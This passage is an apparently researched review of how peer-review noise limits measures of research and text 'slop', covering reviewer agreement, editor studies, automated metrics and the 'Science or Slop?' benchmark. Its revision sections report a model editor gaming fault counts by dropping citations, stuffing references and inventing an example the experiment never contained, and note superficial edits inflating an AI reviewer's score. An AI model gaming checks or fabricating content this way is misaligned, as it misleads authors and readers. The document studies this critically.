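The simulated committees are probably a bit too consistent. Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which the real committees disagreed about 26.6% of the papers that weren't withdrawn. With four reviewers per committee, the simulation gave 21.9%, or 25.7% after allowing for some randomness in the area chairs' decisions. Huang, an independent researcher working alone, made several important choices after seeing the data. The series also covers only nine years, and a modest increase in noise could have gone unnoticed. But the simulation and the two NeurIPS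 experiments give no good evidence that reviewing has got much worse, and they suggest that it was already very noisy in 2014.

### Contribution compared with soundness

An overall score mixes several judgements, and reviewers may agree more on some than on others. In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers gave each paper both an overall score and an impact score of 1 or 2. The impact score was close to a direct rating of research slop, because a 1 meant that the paper made only a small advance and probably wouldn't influence the field much, even if it was "technically correct and well executed".

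The two committees' average impact scores correlated at only 0.27, about half the correlation for overall scores. By the same averaging formula, two single reviewers' impact scores would correlate at about 0.11. The two-point scale lowers the correlation by discarding information, so real agreement may be somewhat higher. But this is the closest thing to a direct test of whether reviewers can agree that a sound paper adds little, and their agreement was weak.

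*Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) supports the same conclusion. It studied F1000Prime, a service where scientists recommend and rate published papers. The agreement coefficient for two scientists' ratings was 0.14 when both classed the paper as a "new finding" and 0.35 when both classed it as a confirmation of earlier work. It may be easier to judge how well a study confirms something than how much a new result matters. The confirmation figure comes from only 223 papers, compared with 3,634 for new findings, but the difference is too large to be mostly due to chance.

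Contribution also matters more to reviewers than anything else they score. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analysed 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, which scored each paper separately for soundness, presentation and contribution. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall score. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) also found that it had the strongest correlation with the overall score, followed by soundness. These results don't show how well reviewers agree about contribution, but if they agree as little as the 2014 impact scores suggest, the criterion that matters most to them is one of the least reliable.

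### Noise or taste

Some of this disagreement looks like error, but calling all of it "noise" assumes that there is a right answer and that reviewers miss it at random. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that scores from pairs of ICLR 2023 reviewers correlated at 0.24 when both had little confidence in their reviews, and at 0.49 when both had the highest confidence. Only 10% of reviewers claimed the highest level. Presumably the confident reviewers knew the subject better, which would mean that part of the disagreement comes from reviewers who don't know enough.

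But people who understand a paper equally well can still want different things from it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) argues that reviewers apply the same official criteria by different standards. Kitch and Shah tried to measure one part of this by working out how the typical ICLR reviewer turns the three separate scores into an overall score, then applying that rule to everyone. This would have changed nearly 16% of decisions.

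This is an estimate of how much it matters that one reviewer cares mostly about soundness and another mostly about contribution. It may overstate the effect of taste, because a reviewer who is merely inconsistent from one paper to the next also departs from the typical rule. It also leaves out differences in the separate scores. Many decisions are close enough that a small change in one score would reverse them. Kitch and Shah calculate that about 30% would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved their score by a single level. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers and found that 19.7% were at least two levels apart on the same paper, while 33.9% gave it the same score.

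One way to tell error from taste is to ask whether the reviewers would still disagree if they had the same information. Suppose one reviewer of the eye-clinic paper praises its language model, and another points out that a receptionist's list does nearly as well. The first reviewer should change their mind after seeing the numbers. But if an eye doctor thinks ten extra appointments are worth having and a machine learning researcher finds them boring, more information won't help. Both can be right, because a paper's contribution depends on who is reading it. The 2021 area chairs described disagreements of both kinds, but Beygelzimer and colleagues heard from both committees about only 18 papers, which is too few to say which kind is more common.

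Making reviewers agree more wouldn't necessarily make them better judges. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They would prefer unavoidable mistakes to be inconsistent, so that an unusual kind of paper has a chance of being accepted somewhere.

### How noise limits any measure of quality

Suppose somebody invents a perfect measure of the quality that reviewers have in common. It still can't match their scores perfectly, because it can't predict individual opinions. A standard formula gives the correlation to expect:

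observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here means the correlation between the average scores of two independent panels. The NeurIPS experiments imply that two single reviews correlate at roughly 0.3. From that starting point, the limits are:

| Reviewers per paper | Correlation between two panels | Highest correlation for a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
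| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If a measure correlates at 0.4 with the average of three reviews, it therefore correlates at about 0.53 with the quality that reviewers share. The two committees' ratings of impact correlated at 0.27, so even a perfect measure of impact would correlate at only about 0.52 with a typical committee's ratings.

Predictions of acceptance have a similar ceiling. Konan and colleagues used the NeurIPS experiments to estimate how often someone would be right if they knew each paper's exact chance of acceptance but not which reviewers it would get. On a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, that person would be right about 80% of the time. Konan and colleagues' best model reached 68% accuracy on ICLR papers, where guessing would get 50%. That is about three-fifths of the possible improvement over guessing, although they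 treat the ceiling as a rough guide because it depends on results from one conference.

The same limit applies when researchers check slop scores against ICLR ratings or annotators' slop labels, since annotators also disagree. A low correlation may mean that the measure is bad or only that the ratings are noisy, and researchers can't tell which without a second set of ratings.

A high correlation can also mislead, because reviewers share biases as well as good judgement. In Feld and colleagues' experiment, editing alone raised economists' scores, so a program that detected only smooth prose would have matched those scores to some extent. Adding reviewers wouldn't expose the problem if they all liked smooth prose. Exposing it would require papers whose contribution is known in advance, such as two versions of the same paper, one with its only new result removed.

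Random noise in reviews matters much less when comparing groups of papers. Individual opinions largely cancel out over thousands of reviews, which is how Kusumegi and colleagues could detect differences of less than a tenth of a point at ICLR. Such a study can show that one kind of paper scores lower on average, even though three reviews are too few to settle whether any particular paper is empty.

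## Measuring slop in passages of text

A few paragraphs should be easier to judge than a whole paper, because an editor can point to the faulty words. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Chantal Shaib and colleagues had professional editors judge news articles and answers to search queries, mark the faulty words and name each fault. The team then tested whether software could do the same.

### From 19 definitions to seven codes

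The 19 people whom the team asked to define slop answered in their own words. The researchers turned the answers into a list of codes, merging ones that overlapped, such as vagueness and low density. They ended up with seven codes under three headings:

| Heading | Code | Fault | Automatic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | Token entropy, idea density |
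| | Relevance | Doesn't address the question or purpose | None |
| Information quality | Factuality | False or misleading statements | None |
| | Bias | One-sided, or has no point of view where it needs one | Share of subjective words |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition, formulaic patterns | Compression ratio, syntactic templates |
| | Coherence | Hard to follow | None |
| | Tone | Unnatural, wordy, too complex or wrong for the audience | Text length and reading grade, for wordiness and complexity only |

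Nine of the 19 definitions mentioned relevance and only seven mentioned factual errors, so most of the people who wrote them didn't treat falsehood as a defining feature of slop.

Five copy-editors tried out the codes and met to discuss their differences, which were mostly about what the terms meant and how many faults to mark, rather than which words were bad. Three of them, each with at least 15 years' experience, went on to the main study. Each read 71 articles and 41 answers, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three read. Some articles were by journalists, and others were AI versions of the same stories, some of them written under instructions to avoid sounding like AI.

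Before marking anything, an editor decided whether the text as a whole was slop. They could answer no and still mark faults.

### What a program can count

Token entropy measures how unsure a language model is about the next word. If the possible next words have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of the next word is 0 if only one word is possible, and 1 bit if two are equally likely. The team used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to calculate the average entropy over each text, and treated a high average as a sign of low density. This interpretation may be backwards, because words that are hard to predict carry more information in Shannon's theory. A high average could equally well come from a dense text.

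For repetition, the team used compression software, which shrinks a file by storing repeated strings only once. The compression ratio is

CR = original size / compressed size

so repetitive text gets a high score. Unfortunately, so does long text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a ratio of 2.62 for a set of full news articles and 2.37 for just their first three sentences, although the same journalists wrote both. AI text isn't always more repetitive by this measure either. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human text compressed to 54% of its size and machine text to only 59%, so the human text was the more repetitive.

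Writers can also repeat a sentence pattern without repeating any words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences, which they call templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a careful study of the northern coast" have the same template. About 95% of short AI-written summaries of film reviews contained a common six-word template, compared with 46% of human-written ones. The difference nearly vanished for summaries of medical trials, where 83% of the human-written ones contained a template, a higher share than for some of the models. Medical reviewers follow a set form so that readers can find what they need.

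Reading-grade formulas estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The Gunning fog index, for example, is

grade = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text that averages 20 words per sentence, with 15% long words, gets a reading grade of 14, which corresponds to about two years of university. "Multifaceted" and "antibiotic" raise the grade equally, although a doctor can usually do without "multifaceted" but not "antibiotic".

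### An empty sentence that scores as dense

Idea density is simple enough to work out by hand. *Talk2Me*, a project on automatic language assessment, uses this version:

idea density = (verbs + adjectives + adverbs + prepositions + conjunctions) / words

The two invented abstracts about programming hints make a good test. The empty one contained this sentence:

> We find that its effectiveness depends on factors such as prior experience and the timing of feedback.

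The informative one contained this:

> A week later, on a test without hints, the students who had waited for hints solved 61% of the problems, and the others solved 48%.

| | Empty sentence | Informative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 2 | 4 |
| Adjectives | 2 | 0 |
| Adverbs | 0 | 1 |
| Prepositions | 3 | 4 |
| Conjunctions | 2 | 1 |
| Total "ideas" | 9 | 10 |
| Words | 17 | 25 |
| Idea density | 0.53 | 0.40 |

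The empty sentence wins. If the two percentages also count as ideas, the informative sentence rises to 0.48, which is still lower.

The formula even fails on the editors' own guide, whose example of low density begins "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation". The full sentence has 19 ideas in 33 words, a density of 0.58, because each empty adjective counts as an idea, and so does each "and" between two of them.

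Idea density may not agree with other measures of meaning. In *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density*, it had a correlation of only 0.05 with another measure of how much meaning people's language contained, though the comparison covered just 30 people. Scores also vary with the kind of text, as *Propositional density* points out, so a low score may only show that somebody is explaining something rather than telling a story.

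### Editors who marked the same words

The three editors often marked the same words but disagreed about which texts were slop:

| Editors | Overlap of marked words | Cohen's kappa for "is this slop?" | Gwet's AC1 for the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Editors 1 and 2 agreed most on which words to mark and least on whether an article was slop. Two editors can mark the same three padded sentences in an article and still disagree about whether it is slop or only needs a light edit.

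The overlap figures probably also overstate how consistent the editors were. They are not corrected for chance, and the scoring procedure counts two editors as agreeing perfectly when neither marks anything. Editors 1 and 2 marked the fewest faults, about six and four per news article, compared with nearly 13 for editor 3. They would therefore have left the most text unmarked, which may partly explain their high overlap.

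Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are both agreement coefficients with the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

but they calculate the agreement expected by chance differently. If both editors call a share q of the texts slop, the expected agreement is

- for kappa, q² + (1 − q)²
- for AC1, 2q(1 − q)

When one answer is rare, kappa can be very low even if people nearly always agree. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether 568 criticisms in human peer reviews were correct. They gave the same answer 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, because nearly all the criticisms were correct and two people who always answered yes would have agreed even more often. AC1 for the same judgments was 0.81.

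Shaib and her co-authors give AC1 for this reason, and warn that their kappa values look poor because few texts were slop. But the editors called 34% of articles slop, which isn't very rare. Editors who labelled texts at random at that rate would agree on 55% of them, which is the chance level used in kappa. The chance level in AC1 is 45%, so the AC1 values in the table imply that pairs of editors gave the same verdict on roughly 52% to 68% of texts. AC1 gives higher values than kappa, but the editors still agreed only slightly more than chance. The negative kappa may itself be due to chance, since all three editors read only 55 of the same texts.

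### What went with the verdict

Editors usually marked more faults in the texts they had called slop. The correlation was 0.70 for news articles and 0.51 for answers. Across all the texts, faults of relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors of the verdict. In news, coherence and bias also predicted it, but factual errors were not a significant predictor. For the answers, which averaged only 55 words, factuality and structure were the strongest predictors, probably because one wrong fact can ruin a short answer, which also has little room for padding.

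The same people gave the verdicts and marked the faults, so these correlations are partly circular. An editor who has just called an article slop will probably look harder for things to mark. The significant predictors also varied by editor. They were density, relevance, factuality and bias for editor 1 and only density for editor 2, while editor 3 had none.

Editors applied the codes for relevance and tone least consistently, although these were two of the strongest predictors of slop overall. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.22 for relevance and 0.20 for tone, compared with 0.76 for factuality.

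### Software and language models as editors

The team then trained simple statistical models to predict the verdicts from features that software can count. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random slop text above a random text that isn't slop, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best models used only syntax, such as sentence nesting, noun phrase length and the frequency of the passive voice. Their AUROC was 0.64 ± 0.06 with one method and 0.68 ± 0.09 with the other. On news articles alone, the measures chosen to match the codes did better than syntax, so syntax may not be the best guide in general.

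Language models did worse. The team gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the editors' guide and asked for a verdict on each text:

| Model | Texts it called slop | Share of those that editors also called slop | Share of the editors' slop it found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

If a program had labeled texts as slop at random, about 34% of those labels would have been correct. GPT-5's precision was barely higher than that, and DeepSeek-V3's was lower. The low kappa values don't by themselves show that the models did badly, because the editors' agreement with each other fell in the same range. The stronger evidence against the models is that they flagged very little as slop.

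GPT-5 was also bad at finding the faulty words. Editors had marked only 14% of the text it flagged, and it flagged 11% of the text they had marked. Giving it five worked examples didn't help. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, reached 32% and 30% on these measures after training on marked-up text, which suggests that the written guide leaves out much of what editors look for.

When the team instead asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it marked 374 passages, far more than the editors' 135. It found at least one fault in 80% of articles, and the editors found one in 82%. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* takes this as a sign that GPT-5 and the editors largely agree about which articles have faults, because the editors also found a fault in 81% of the articles GPT-5 picked. But picking articles at random would have given about 82%, because that is the share of all articles in which the editors found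 a fault.

All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Combining several models might not help much if they make the same mistakes. *HoWToBench* (2026) found that five models gave pieces of writing highly correlated scores, and suggested that the models share biases.

### Learning from what editors change

A model can also learn what is wrong with a text from professional writers' edits. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a writing-quality model on AI-written paragraphs that professionals had edited and scored from 1 to 10 before and after the edits. On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons between two texts, it picked the better one 74% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 64% for o3.

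The 74% is an average over five very different sets of comparisons. On a set that paired human with AI text, the model was right 99.8% of the time, but an AI detector got 100%, so that set mainly tests whether a program can tell human text from AI text. When both texts were by people, the model was right 67% of the time. When ordinary chatbot users had chosen the winner, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

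Lay readers may want something different from a text than experts do. In one test in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred the human text 83% of the time and lay readers 44%. Lay readers often explained their choices by saying that a text "flows well". Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to padded text.

Shaib and her co-authors tested the writing-quality model on their own texts. For news articles, its scores correlated at 0.48 with the number of faults editors had marked, but at only 0.25 with whether the editors had called the article slop. For the short answers, both correlations were below 0.2.

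Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested how much the content of a text affects its score. When several language models wrote a literary passage from a 30-word description, their median scores were between 4.8 and 6.6. The newest models scored about 7 when they were given 150 to 200 words of detail. This is mildly encouraging for detecting empty writing, but the extra details came from published literary works, and a made-up experimental result might raise the score just as much.

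### Repetition from one text to the next

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, ranked 18 language models by how sloppy their everyday writing is. Each model wrote emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages for 112 tasks, up to ten times per task. The score for each type of writing combines four measures on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.35 × excess length + 0.30 × repeated openings + 0.20 × uniform paragraph lengths + 0.15 × stock phrases

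For social posts and essays, the score leaves out paragraph lengths and reweights the rest. Kimi K2.6 got the best overall score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the worst, 40.6. Roongta and colleagues tried 500 other sets of weights, and none gave the same ranking of all 18 models. Website visitors also compared pairs of texts and picked the sloppier one. Their choices barely correlated with the scores (−0.12), but there were too few votes to tell whether people's judgments really differ from the scores.

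Some of the rejected measures are more informative than the ranking. Compression ratios didn't separate the models. Variety of vocabulary did, but every model had a more varied vocabulary than the human writers in all four types of writing. The models repeated themselves across separate attempts at a task. Mistral Large, for instance, usually began all its answers to a task with the same five words. If the same is true of research papers, an editor who read fifty AI-written papers would see a pattern that a reviewer who read only one could miss.

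Roongta and colleagues also ran 18 of the texts through the AI detector Pangram, which correctly labelled every one 100% AI-generated. Its scores therefore couldn't separate the sloppier texts from the better ones.

### The same words can be a contribution or a copy

*SlopBench* doesn't cover truth or usefulness, and none of the measures of density, repetition or readability compares a passage with what its readers already know. If a second team republished the informative abstract about programming hints word for word, the copy would contribute nothing new, but it would have the same entropy, idea density, compression ratio and reading grade as the original. An editor who hadn't seen the original would also find the same faults in the copy.

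Dense technical writing can be empty for the same reason. Specialist reviewers didn't recognise the "resonance graph" as an existing method, and a copy-editor would have been even less likely to. The editors' codes might work better for research if specialists applied them, because a specialist can tell whether a paragraph gives its readers any information. But the specialists' verdicts would then depend on how much they thought the text contributed, and reviewers already find it very hard to agree on that.

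Some of the measures would also penalise good papers. Careful scientists use the same term every time they mean the same thing, which makes their writing more repetitive. A replication should also describe its procedure in much the same way as the original.

Making editors or reviewers more consistent wouldn't solve this, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) makes the same point about labelling in general. Judging passages separately also misses faults that depend on several parts of a paper. For example, an abstract may credit a new component with a gain that a table shows came from tuning. *Science or Slop?* (2026) therefore uses evidence from the whole paper, including its tables and code.

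## Measuring slop across a whole paper

In *Science or Slop?*, Oh and colleagues measure "scientific slop", in which each section of a paper looks plausible but the reasoning between sections breaks down. Suppose the introduction of the eye-clinic paper promises a model for hospitals in general, the methods section describes a test at one clinic, and the conclusion recommends the model to hospitals everywhere. That paper would be slop in this sense.

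A program can't easily check whether a conclusion follows from a study, so Oh and colleagues count six visible signs that the parts of a paper may not be connected.

### Six faults that a program can count

For each sign, the program divides the paper into n units, such as sentences or tables, and checks each one. If h(u) is 1 when unit u has the fault and 0 when it doesn't, the paper's score is

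score = (h(u₁) + h(u₂) + … + h(uₙ)) / n

This is the share of units with the fault, so a paper with 20 units and 6 faults scores 0.3. The six measures are:

1. Cross-section references. The units are the paper's sections and its labelled tables, figures and equations. A unit has the fault if no other section refers to it. In the eye-clinic paper, this could be a table of results that the conclusion never mentions.
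2. Macro redundancy. A sentence has the fault if at least half of it consists of eight-word sequences that an earlier section already used. An example is a sentence that the authors pasted from the abstract into the conclusion.
3. Argument graph. A language model picks out the key claims in the introduction, such as a claim to beat earlier methods. A second model works out which other sentence makes each claim easiest to predict. If that sentence comes later, the claim has the fault. The eye-clinic authors might announce that their model reads doctors' notes, and explain only afterwards that the notes often mention why patients miss appointments.
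4. Citation isolation. A sentence that cites earlier work has the fault if it doesn't connect that work to any other. An example is a sentence that says only that a 2008 paper predicted missed appointments from age and distance.
5. Figure exposition. The program checks the diagram of the method for six kinds of material that Oh and colleagues think belong elsewhere, including experimental settings, a key to the symbols and numbered stages. A diagram with a key and numbered stages has two of the six, so it scores 0.33.
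6. Evidence gap. The whole paper is one unit. It scores 1 if it has a table of results but no concrete example anywhere, even in an appendix. The eye-clinic paper would score 1 if it reported 840 correct predictions and never showed one.

Some of these rules are questionable. For example, "Several teams have predicted missed appointments" passes the citation test if it cites two papers, but "The best published method catches 830 of the 1,000, ten fewer than ours" fails because it compares the earlier work only with the present paper. Most readers would learn more from the second sentence. Other rules are questionable because many good introductions state a claim before justifying it, and because a clinic may have no right to publish a patient's record.

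### The 390 pairs

Oh and colleagues tested the measures on 390 AI-written papers, each paired with a human-written one. They tried to match the papers in each pair by type and research problem, but some pairs share only a broader research area.

Of the AI papers, 143 came from FARS, a system that proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 417-hour run that produced 166 papers for about $1,120 each. The other 247 AI papers were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI as first author. Many had a lot of human help. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in only 23.3% of submissions.

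Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the AI paper gets the worse score, and guessing would give 0.5. The last column below shows how many AI papers each method catches when its cutoff is set to wrongly flag 5% of the human papers.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | AI papers caught |
|---|---|---|
| All six measures combined | 0.859 | 27% |
| Cross-section references | 0.905 | 65% |
| Figure exposition | 0.809 | 36% |
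| Citation isolation | 0.793 | 44% |
| Evidence gap | 0.764 | 0% |
| Macro redundancy | 0.723 | 47% |
| Argument graph | 0.586 | 16% |
| Binoculars (text detector) | 0.687 | 24% |
| CycleReviewer (automated reviewer) | 0.685 | 5% |

Binoculars estimates whether AI wrote a text from how predictable its words are to two language models. CycleReviewer, a model trained on real peer reviews, takes the whole paper as input. Each was the best of its kind in the comparison, and the combined score beat both easily.

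The win over text detectors is less impressive because Binoculars is a weak baseline. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had leading models rewrite passages of mathematical papers and then tried to detect the rewritten passages. With a cutoff that allowed one false alarm per thousand human passages, Binoculars caught 0.2% of the AI-written prose. The detector Pangram 4 caught about 80% with its standard settings. Oh and colleagues used Pangram to screen some of their human papers but left it out of their comparison.

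### Why one measure beats all six

The combined score is less accurate than cross-section references alone. It averages all six measures, normally with equal weight, so the weak ones dilute the strong one. The evidence gap probably does the most harm because it is all or nothing. A human paper without a concrete example gets the same penalty as if its cross-reference score had dropped from the best possible value to the worst. The all-or-nothing scoring also explains the 0% in the table. More than 5% of the human papers evidently lack an example, so any cutoff that caught the AI papers without one would flag too many human papers.

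It isn't clear that AI systems in general neglect cross-references. FARS drafts its papers section by section, and its developers set it up to write short papers. Either choice could lead to fewer references between sections, and a developer could probably fix that by adding a sentence to its instructions.

The file formats may also have helped. Oh and colleagues read the human papers from their LaTeX source files, which label every cross-reference explicitly. For 229 of the 247 Agents4Science papers, they had to reconstruct this structure from the PDF. If the software missed some references, the AI papers would look less connected than they were. When they compared the two formats on 18 papers, they recovered nearly all the section headings, but headings are easier to find than references. Separate results for the FARS papers, which don't have this problem, would help settle the question,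 but the published accuracy figures pool both groups.

A bigger problem is the choice of human papers. All of them had been accepted at leading venues, while most of the AI papers hadn't passed any comparable test. Agents4Science accepted only 48 of its 247, and when human experts reviewed 140 of the FARS papers, only 16 had an average rating high enough for acceptance at a conference like ICLR. Differences between the two groups may therefore largely reflect the quality of the papers rather than whether an AI wrote them. A fairer test would also pair AI papers with rejected human ones.

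### Papers that ICLR reviewers rated

Oh and colleagues partly address this by applying the measures to 1,177 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. They first used the FARS pairs to convert a paper's combined score into a probability that AI wrote it. This probability averaged 26% for ICLR papers rated 2 and 12% for those rated 9. In all nine years, including those before ChatGPT, a rejected paper was more likely than not to have a worse score than an accepted one.

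The measures therefore seem to reflect something about quality as well as authorship, even though reviewers' ratings are noisy. But Oh and colleagues chose papers to cover the whole range of ratings in every year, so very good and very bad papers are more common in the sample than among real conference submissions. This probably makes the measures look better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones than they are, because most submissions fall in the middle, where the differences are smaller.

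They also examined 691 submissions from 2026 and found that papers with more scientific slop got lower scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. They describe these papers as human-written but deliberately included some with a high share of AI text according to Pangram, so part of the result may again come from the difference between AI and human papers. Strong papers also tend to do well on all three criteria, so a measure can correlate with contribution even if it only captures soundness or presentation.

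The six measures don't assess whether a result is new or important. If the eye-clinic paper referred to every table from another section, connected all its citations, tidied its diagram and showed one patient's prediction, its score would be close to perfect. Its model would still catch only ten more missed appointments than the best published method.

The FARS reviews show how much this leaves out. Tang and colleagues collected 282 reviews from volunteers with experience of peer review, who knew that AI had written the papers. They used Claude to sort the criticisms:

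| Criticism | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Too few datasets or subject areas | 46.8% |
| Missing ablations | 31.9% |
| Weak baselines | 30.1% |
| Any problem with writing or presentation | 20.2% |

The average score out of 4 was 2.46 for presentation but only 2.00 for contribution. Contribution also correlated much more strongly with the overall rating (0.74, against 0.45 for presentation). A program that counts cross-references can't find a missing ablation, so it would miss many of the faults that these reviewers cared about most.

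### If a conference used the score as a filter

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which AI wrote 200, and investigates every paper above the 5% cutoff. The combined score catches 27.2% of the AI papers, or about 54, and wrongly flags 5% of the 800 human papers, or 40. The chance that AI wrote a flagged paper is

P(AI | flagged) = (0.272 × 200) / (0.272 × 200 + 0.05 × 800) = 54.4 / 94.4 ≈ 0.58

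So people wrote about 42% of the flagged papers, and about 146 AI papers are not flagged. If papers were flagged on cross-section references alone, people would have written only 24% of the flagged papers.

An AI share of one in five is realistic for some venues but not others. Huang and colleagues detected AI writing in 23.1% of the prose passages they checked from mathematics papers posted in August 2026. At NeurIPS (2026), the chairs of the track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, found that 28.2% of submissions got Pangram's maximum score of 100%. In a sample from the evaluations and datasets track, only 2.1% did. If those were the true shares of AI papers, AI would have written about 68% of the papers flagged in the first track and 10% in the second.

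These percentages are probably too high, because the 5% cutoff comes from human papers accepted at leading venues. Rejected human papers tend to have worse scores, so more of them would exceed the cutoff. If the score wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary human submissions, AI would have written only 40% of the flagged papers in the 1,000-paper example.

A 5% error rate is also far too high for rejecting papers automatically. If people had written all 969 position papers, the score would still have flagged about 48 of them. The NeurIPS chairs relied on Pangram partly because audits had put its false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrong flag. They still rejected outright only the 178 strongest cases, and in another 123 they let authors appeal by showing earlier versions of their text.

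The NeurIPS rule restricted AI writing, so the chairs only had to find out how authors had used AI. A conference that wanted to exclude research slop would have a harder job, because some of the 40 human papers in the example may be empty, and some of the 54 AI papers may contain a result that readers need.

### Asking a model to remove the faults

A list of specific faults is more useful to an author than a verdict that a paper looks AI-written, because the author can try to fix the faults. Oh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 revise each AI paper up to three times. When they asked it only to improve the paper, most of the measured faults remained.

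They then gave the model a definition of each fault, advice on how to repair it and a list of places where it occurred. They didn't show it any scores or formulas. They also told it not to invent anything and not to add references that the text didn't use. It often removed the fault from the count without improving the paper:

- One paper had a sentence that repeated the abstract. The model reworded it and dropped its four citations, so readers could no longer trace the earlier work.
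- Another paper had a table that no other section mentioned. The model filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which only told readers where to look.
- A third paper had no concrete example. The model made up a physics question about a rubber ball falling five metres, complete with an answer, although the experiment had no such question.

The revised papers had fewer measured faults in redundancy, cross-references and citations than the accepted human-written papers. A conference that used these measures would have preferred the revised papers.

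Oh and colleagues' own system, SciSlopHarness, uses the same editing model and a similar list of faults. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, then checks every change against the original paper and any available code and experiment records, and reverses the changes they don't support. In the first paper, the system removed the repetition and kept all four citations. In the second, it added one reference to the table, where the authors claimed that their method worked with many settings, and stated what the table showed. In the third, the editing model again invented an example. Claude Sonnet 5 removed it, and the final version stated that the paper had only overall scores.

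To compare the methods, Oh and colleagues added up how far the revised papers were from the human average on each measure:

| Revision | Total distance from human papers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.780 |
| Best general revision (Claude Code) | 1.395 |
| List of faults, no checker | 2.307 |
| SciSlopHarness | 0.519 |

SciSlopHarness reduced the remaining distance by 63% compared with Claude Code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only SciSlopHarness could edit images, and a paper that admits to having no example gets half credit for the evidence gap. The argument-graph distance is identical to three decimal places for the unrevised papers and all four rival methods, which suggests it may not have been measured again. Without the three affected measures, the reduction is still 53%.

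The distances may be on a different scale from the original scores. The papers revised from the list of faults were 0.40 below the human average for redundancy. Since a score can't be below zero, the human average would have to be at least 0.40. That would mean at least 40% of the sentences in accepted human papers mostly repeat earlier sections, which is hard to believe.

A more basic limitation is that Oh and colleagues judged the revisions mainly by the same six measures that had guided the revising. They checked that the revisions kept the citations and numbers, but they didn't ask reviewers whether the revised papers were better. In the examples, checking changes against the records did prevent some serious damage.

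### When the score becomes the goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the revision experiment, this was clearest when Oh and colleagues tested SciSlopHarness with parts removed. Papers got closer to the human averages without the checker than with it (a distance of 0.11, compared with 0.17), so a developer who looked only at the scores would have left it out. But leaving it out damaged the papers. In 23% of rounds, the editor broke a basic rule, such as the ban on removing a citation or a reported number, which never happened with the full system.

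Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) found something similar without using a score. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, they had four language models write new introductions for 76 published linguistics papers. They analysed the results with a standard account of introductions, in which authors establish a topic, point out a gap in what is known and explain how their study fills it. The models' introductions were more uniform than those of human authors, who often left out one of these steps or changed the order.

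When Sadallah and colleagues gave the models the definitions of the steps, the introductions became even more rigid. Nearly all of them included all three steps, and for three of the four models the balance between steps moved further from that of human-written introductions. The instructions explicitly allowed the steps to recur and come in any order, but the models seem to have used a description of what introductions often do as a list of things to include.

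Authors can do the same with any score that helps decide whether their paper is accepted. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial automated edits raised an AI reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. The six measures would be even easier to satisfy, because Oh and colleagues have published the exact rules. Suppose the people who submitted the 200 AI papers in the conference example kept revising them until only two papers exceeded the cutoff, while the human authors didn't know about the score. The conference would flag 42 papers, 40 of them written by people.

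Checking a paper against its experiment records is harder to cheat, because an author would have to fake the records as well. But it requires authors to share them, and in this benchmark only the FARS papers came with the code behind their results. The check also tests only whether a paper reports its experiments accurately, so a paper can pass even if its experiments found nothing new.

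## Language models as judges of substance and novelty

Counting cross-references can't show whether a paper's result is new. A language model can read the paper and look for earlier work, so it seems better suited to judging contribution. Language models did badly at labelling slop passages, and the best automated reviewer that Oh and colleagues tested caught only 5% of the AI-written papers, but those models judged each text on its own.

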